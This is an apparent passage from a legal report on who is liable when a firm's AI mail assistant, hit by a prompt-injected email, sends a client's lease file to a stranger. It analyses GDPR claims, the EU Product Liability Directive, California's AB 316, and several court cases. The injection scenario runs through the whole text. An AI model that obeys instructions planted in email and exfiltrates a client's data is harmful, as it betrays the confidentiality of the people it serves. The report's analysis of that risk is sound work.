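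The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows a controller to use only the personal data its purpose requires, so least privilege is partly a legal duty in the EU. The firm would struggle to justify using one credential for two million messages when separate credentials would prevent only searches of a colleague's mail. The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk, considering cost and the state of the art, which gives regulators a reason to look at published guidance.

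After a leak, the firm has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a client phones at 18:00 on Friday and staff confirm the leak immediately, the deadline is 18:00 on Monday. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring firms to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, so the firm should check the current text when writing its response plan. When the risk to individuals is high, the firm must also tell them without undue delay. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller.

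American deadlines for reporting a data breach vary by state. California requires businesses to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, but only if it involves kinds of data listed in the law, such as a name together with a bank account number and access code. A leaked lease might contain none of these, though the firm's contract with Ms Okafor might still require it to tell her.

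To claim compensation under the GDPR, Ms Okafor must show an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages* (Arpali, 2026) describes a tension between giving people effective redress and avoiding automatic payment for every infringement. Cases are hard when the victim has lost control of information but has not lost money.

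In case C-687/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a mistake similar to the example of the two clients named Martin. Staff at an electronics shop accidentally gave one customer's purchase documents, including income and bank details, to another customer, and got them back within half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage if the recipient never learned what the documents contained. If the wrong Martin deletes the email unopened, the other Martin may therefore have no claim. Ms Okafor's case is stronger because the recipient set out to steal her file.

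In another case, about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court decided that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. The firm would need its permission settings, test results and logs to prove this. A firm that kept no records might lose even if its security had been reasonable. The court also decided that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

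### The new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet as a service, according to the recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

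The hypothetical firm could count as the manufacturer of an assistant that its technical staff first put into service in January 2027, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The company that supplied the model could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

Despite this wide reach, the directive probably wouldn't help Ms Okafor. It covers only these kinds of damage:

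- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

The list does not include loss of confidentiality. She could claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for embarrassment or a failed business deal. The directive does cover destroyed data, so a home user could claim if an assistant deleted ten years of family photographs while tidying a mailbox. A company could not, because only natural persons can claim.

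Where the directive does apply, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and this would include an attacker's.

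The manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence is unlikely to work for prompt injection. Researchers have known about it since 2022, and the defence doesn't cover known defects that nobody can fix. The manufacturer would do better to argue that an assistant with some remaining vulnerability is still as safe as people are entitled to expect.

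A directive also needs national legislation before people can rely on it against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with Member State transposition* (2026) listed three countries that had finished transposing the directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Austria had only a ministerial draft in November, and Bulgaria had not yet sent its bill to parliament. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025, so the GDPR is the only other EU-wide law that covers leaked files.

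### Negligence, agency and California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies from arguing in court that they did nothing wrong because the assistant acted on its own. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. In the firm's case, that includes the model provider, the technical staff's employer and probably the connector's maker if the connector itself uses AI.

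Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. Ms Okafor would still have to prove a lack of "ordinary care or skill", the general standard that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* quotes from existing law. Unions supported the bill, and the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

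The firm can also blame the stranger who sent the email, but whether that works depends on whether the attack was foreseeable. If the risk of a crime is what made a defendant's conduct careless, American courts generally don't excuse the defendant because a criminal intervened. Someone who leaves a client's documents in an unlocked car can't escape blame by pointing to the thief. The firm connected an assistant to its mail after official warnings about this kind of attack, so it would have trouble calling the attack unforeseeable.

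In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, so an AI assistant doesn't qualify. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The firm therefore can't shift blame to its assistant as it might to an independent contractor. The assistant can also create obligations, because under a uniform law on electronic transactions that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract without a person reviewing it. If the assistant emails the landlord to accept a renewal, the firm or Ms Okafor may be bound by it, depending on whether she had authorised the firm to accept for her.

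### What courts have decided about attribution

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow that. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a "remarkable submission", found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

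This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't involve hacking or tool use. It is most relevant to the wrong renewal date. If Ms Okafor missed her renewal because the assistant emailed her a date from an old lease, the firm could hardly argue that she should have checked with a person.

*Mobley v. Workday* is about whether a software supplier can be liable alongside its customers. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at companies that used them. In July 2024, a federal court in California let him pursue the claim that Workday was legally an "agent" of those employers, because they had delegated to it a task that people had traditionally done. In May 2025, the court let his age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. The agent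 theory also rests on the wording of employment statutes, so it would not automatically make a model provider responsible for leaked mail.

The most recent case, by contrast, favored the supplier. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order.

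Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help. It also pointed out that Amazon's interpretation could expose users to criminal liability. The case would be different if a supplier's own servers opened the website, so Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections.

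The court said it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes negligence. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but thinks Perplexity may face other legal theories. Commenting on the post, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users, since Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service. The Software & Information Industry Association complained that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

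MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's attempt to reverse the ruling. The lawsuit has gone back to the district court and isn't over, because the decision concerned only a temporary order.

| Case | Who answered for the system | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The company that put the chatbot on its website | Hijacked assistants, and the chatbot supplier's share |
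| *Mobley* | Possibly the supplier, along with its customers | Whether any discrimination occurred |
| *Perplexity* | The user, for access under computer fraud law | Negligence, contract and other claims |

None of these courts accepted that software could itself bear responsibility. They applied different laws to different relationships, so any general rule for assistants drawn from their decisions would be a guess.

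### Who could claim over the leaked file

Ms Okafor's easiest claim is against the firm, because she gave it her documents and can prove that they were sent from its mailbox. The table lists the main claims arising from the injected email. The GDPR rows apply only in the EU.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Okafor against the firm, under the GDPR | An infringement, damage and a causal link | Proving damage, since the firm must defend its own security |
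| Ms Okafor against the firm, in contract or negligence | A broken promise or lack of reasonable care, and a loss | Putting a value on lost confidentiality |
| Ms Okafor against the model provider, under the GDPR | That it broke a processor's duties or ignored the firm's instructions | A fooled model may not amount to either |
| Ms Okafor against the model provider, in negligence | A duty to someone who isn't its customer, and lack of care | No accepted failure rate |
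| The firm against the model provider | A broken contractual promise | The terms promise little about injection |
| The firm against the connector's maker | A broken promise or a known flaw that it concealed | Proving what it knew |

She could also sue the thief, if anyone ever identifies one.

The claim against the firm depends heavily on how it configured the assistant. If the firm let it read every mailbox and send to any address, Ms Okafor can name two easy precautions that would have reduced or stopped the leak. Suppose instead that the firm had limited the assistant to one client's folder and required approval for new recipients, but an employee approved a convincing request. The firm might then persuade a court that it took reasonable care, although in many places it would still be liable for the employee's carelessness.

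A claim against the provider is strongest when the provider knew of a risk that the firm couldn't have known about. If the provider's tests showed that an update had tripled the success rate of injections, and it released the update without warning customers, Ms Okafor could argue that this was careless without relying on an industry standard, though she would need a court order to obtain the test results. If the provider had published the weakness and advised customers to restrict outgoing mail, most of the blame would shift back to the firm.

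### How contracts move the loss

Ms Okafor never signed the contract between the firm and its provider, so it can't take away her rights, but it determines who ultimately pays.

Suppose she recovers $100,000 from the firm, and a court finds that the provider's mistake caused the whole leak. The provider's terms limit its liability to the fees paid in the past twelve months, a common cap. At $30 a month for each of 40 employees, those fees come to $14,400, so the firm bears the other $85,600. If she sues the provider instead, the firm might still have to pay under a clause like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, which requires the customer to cover certain claims.

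The firm could ask for a higher limit for data breaches, an exception for defects that the provider knew about, and prompt notice of security incidents. If the provider refuses, the firm can buy insurance, after checking that the policy covers losses caused by AI, or give the assistant less access so that the firm could afford the largest plausible loss.

A developer could limit its liability in its contracts with clients, but courts often refuse to enforce unfair limits against consumers. The new Product Liability Directive bars any contractual limits on liability for the damage it covers.

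### Who ought to pay?

One argument for holding deployers liable is that they control what the assistant can access and benefit from the time it saves. Liability also gives the firm a reason to spend $3,000 on its list of approved recipients, and gives Ms Okafor one obvious defendant that she already knows.

Holding model providers liable makes sense for a different kind of precaution, one that protects many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same model, and each expects to lose $500 a year to prompt injections. Better training that halved those losses would save $2.5 million a year in total but only $250 per firm. If the training cost $1 million, no single customer would pay for it, but a provider that bore the losses would. Without liability, the provider can't count on customers to pay more for a safer model, because they can't easily tell which model is safer, as the empty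 safety fields in the AI Agent Index suggest.

Providers can object that they would be insuring thousands of configurations they never chose. A firm that knows its provider will pay for any harm has less reason to restrict its assistant, and careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices.

If the firm and the provider are both liable, the victim doesn't have to work out whose mistake mattered more before anyone pays. In California, a victim can collect all of the financial loss from either defendant, but each defendant owes only its own share for distress. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the firm and 30% to the provider, and awards Ms Okafor $80,000 for financial loss and $20,000 for distress. She could collect $94,000 from the firm and would have to pursue the provider for the remaining $6,000. If the firm went bankrupt, she could collect $86,000 from the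 provider.

Shared liability is the best of these arrangements for leaked files, provided that the small firm can recover the provider's share afterwards. If their contract prevents this, the small firm ends up paying for defects it couldn't see. The EU's directive lets a small software supplier agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from it, but it doesn't similarly protect a small firm that builds on a large company's model. Legislators could fill that gap without making providers liable for every leak, by making liability limits unenforceable when the provider knew of a serious weakness and didn't tell its customers.
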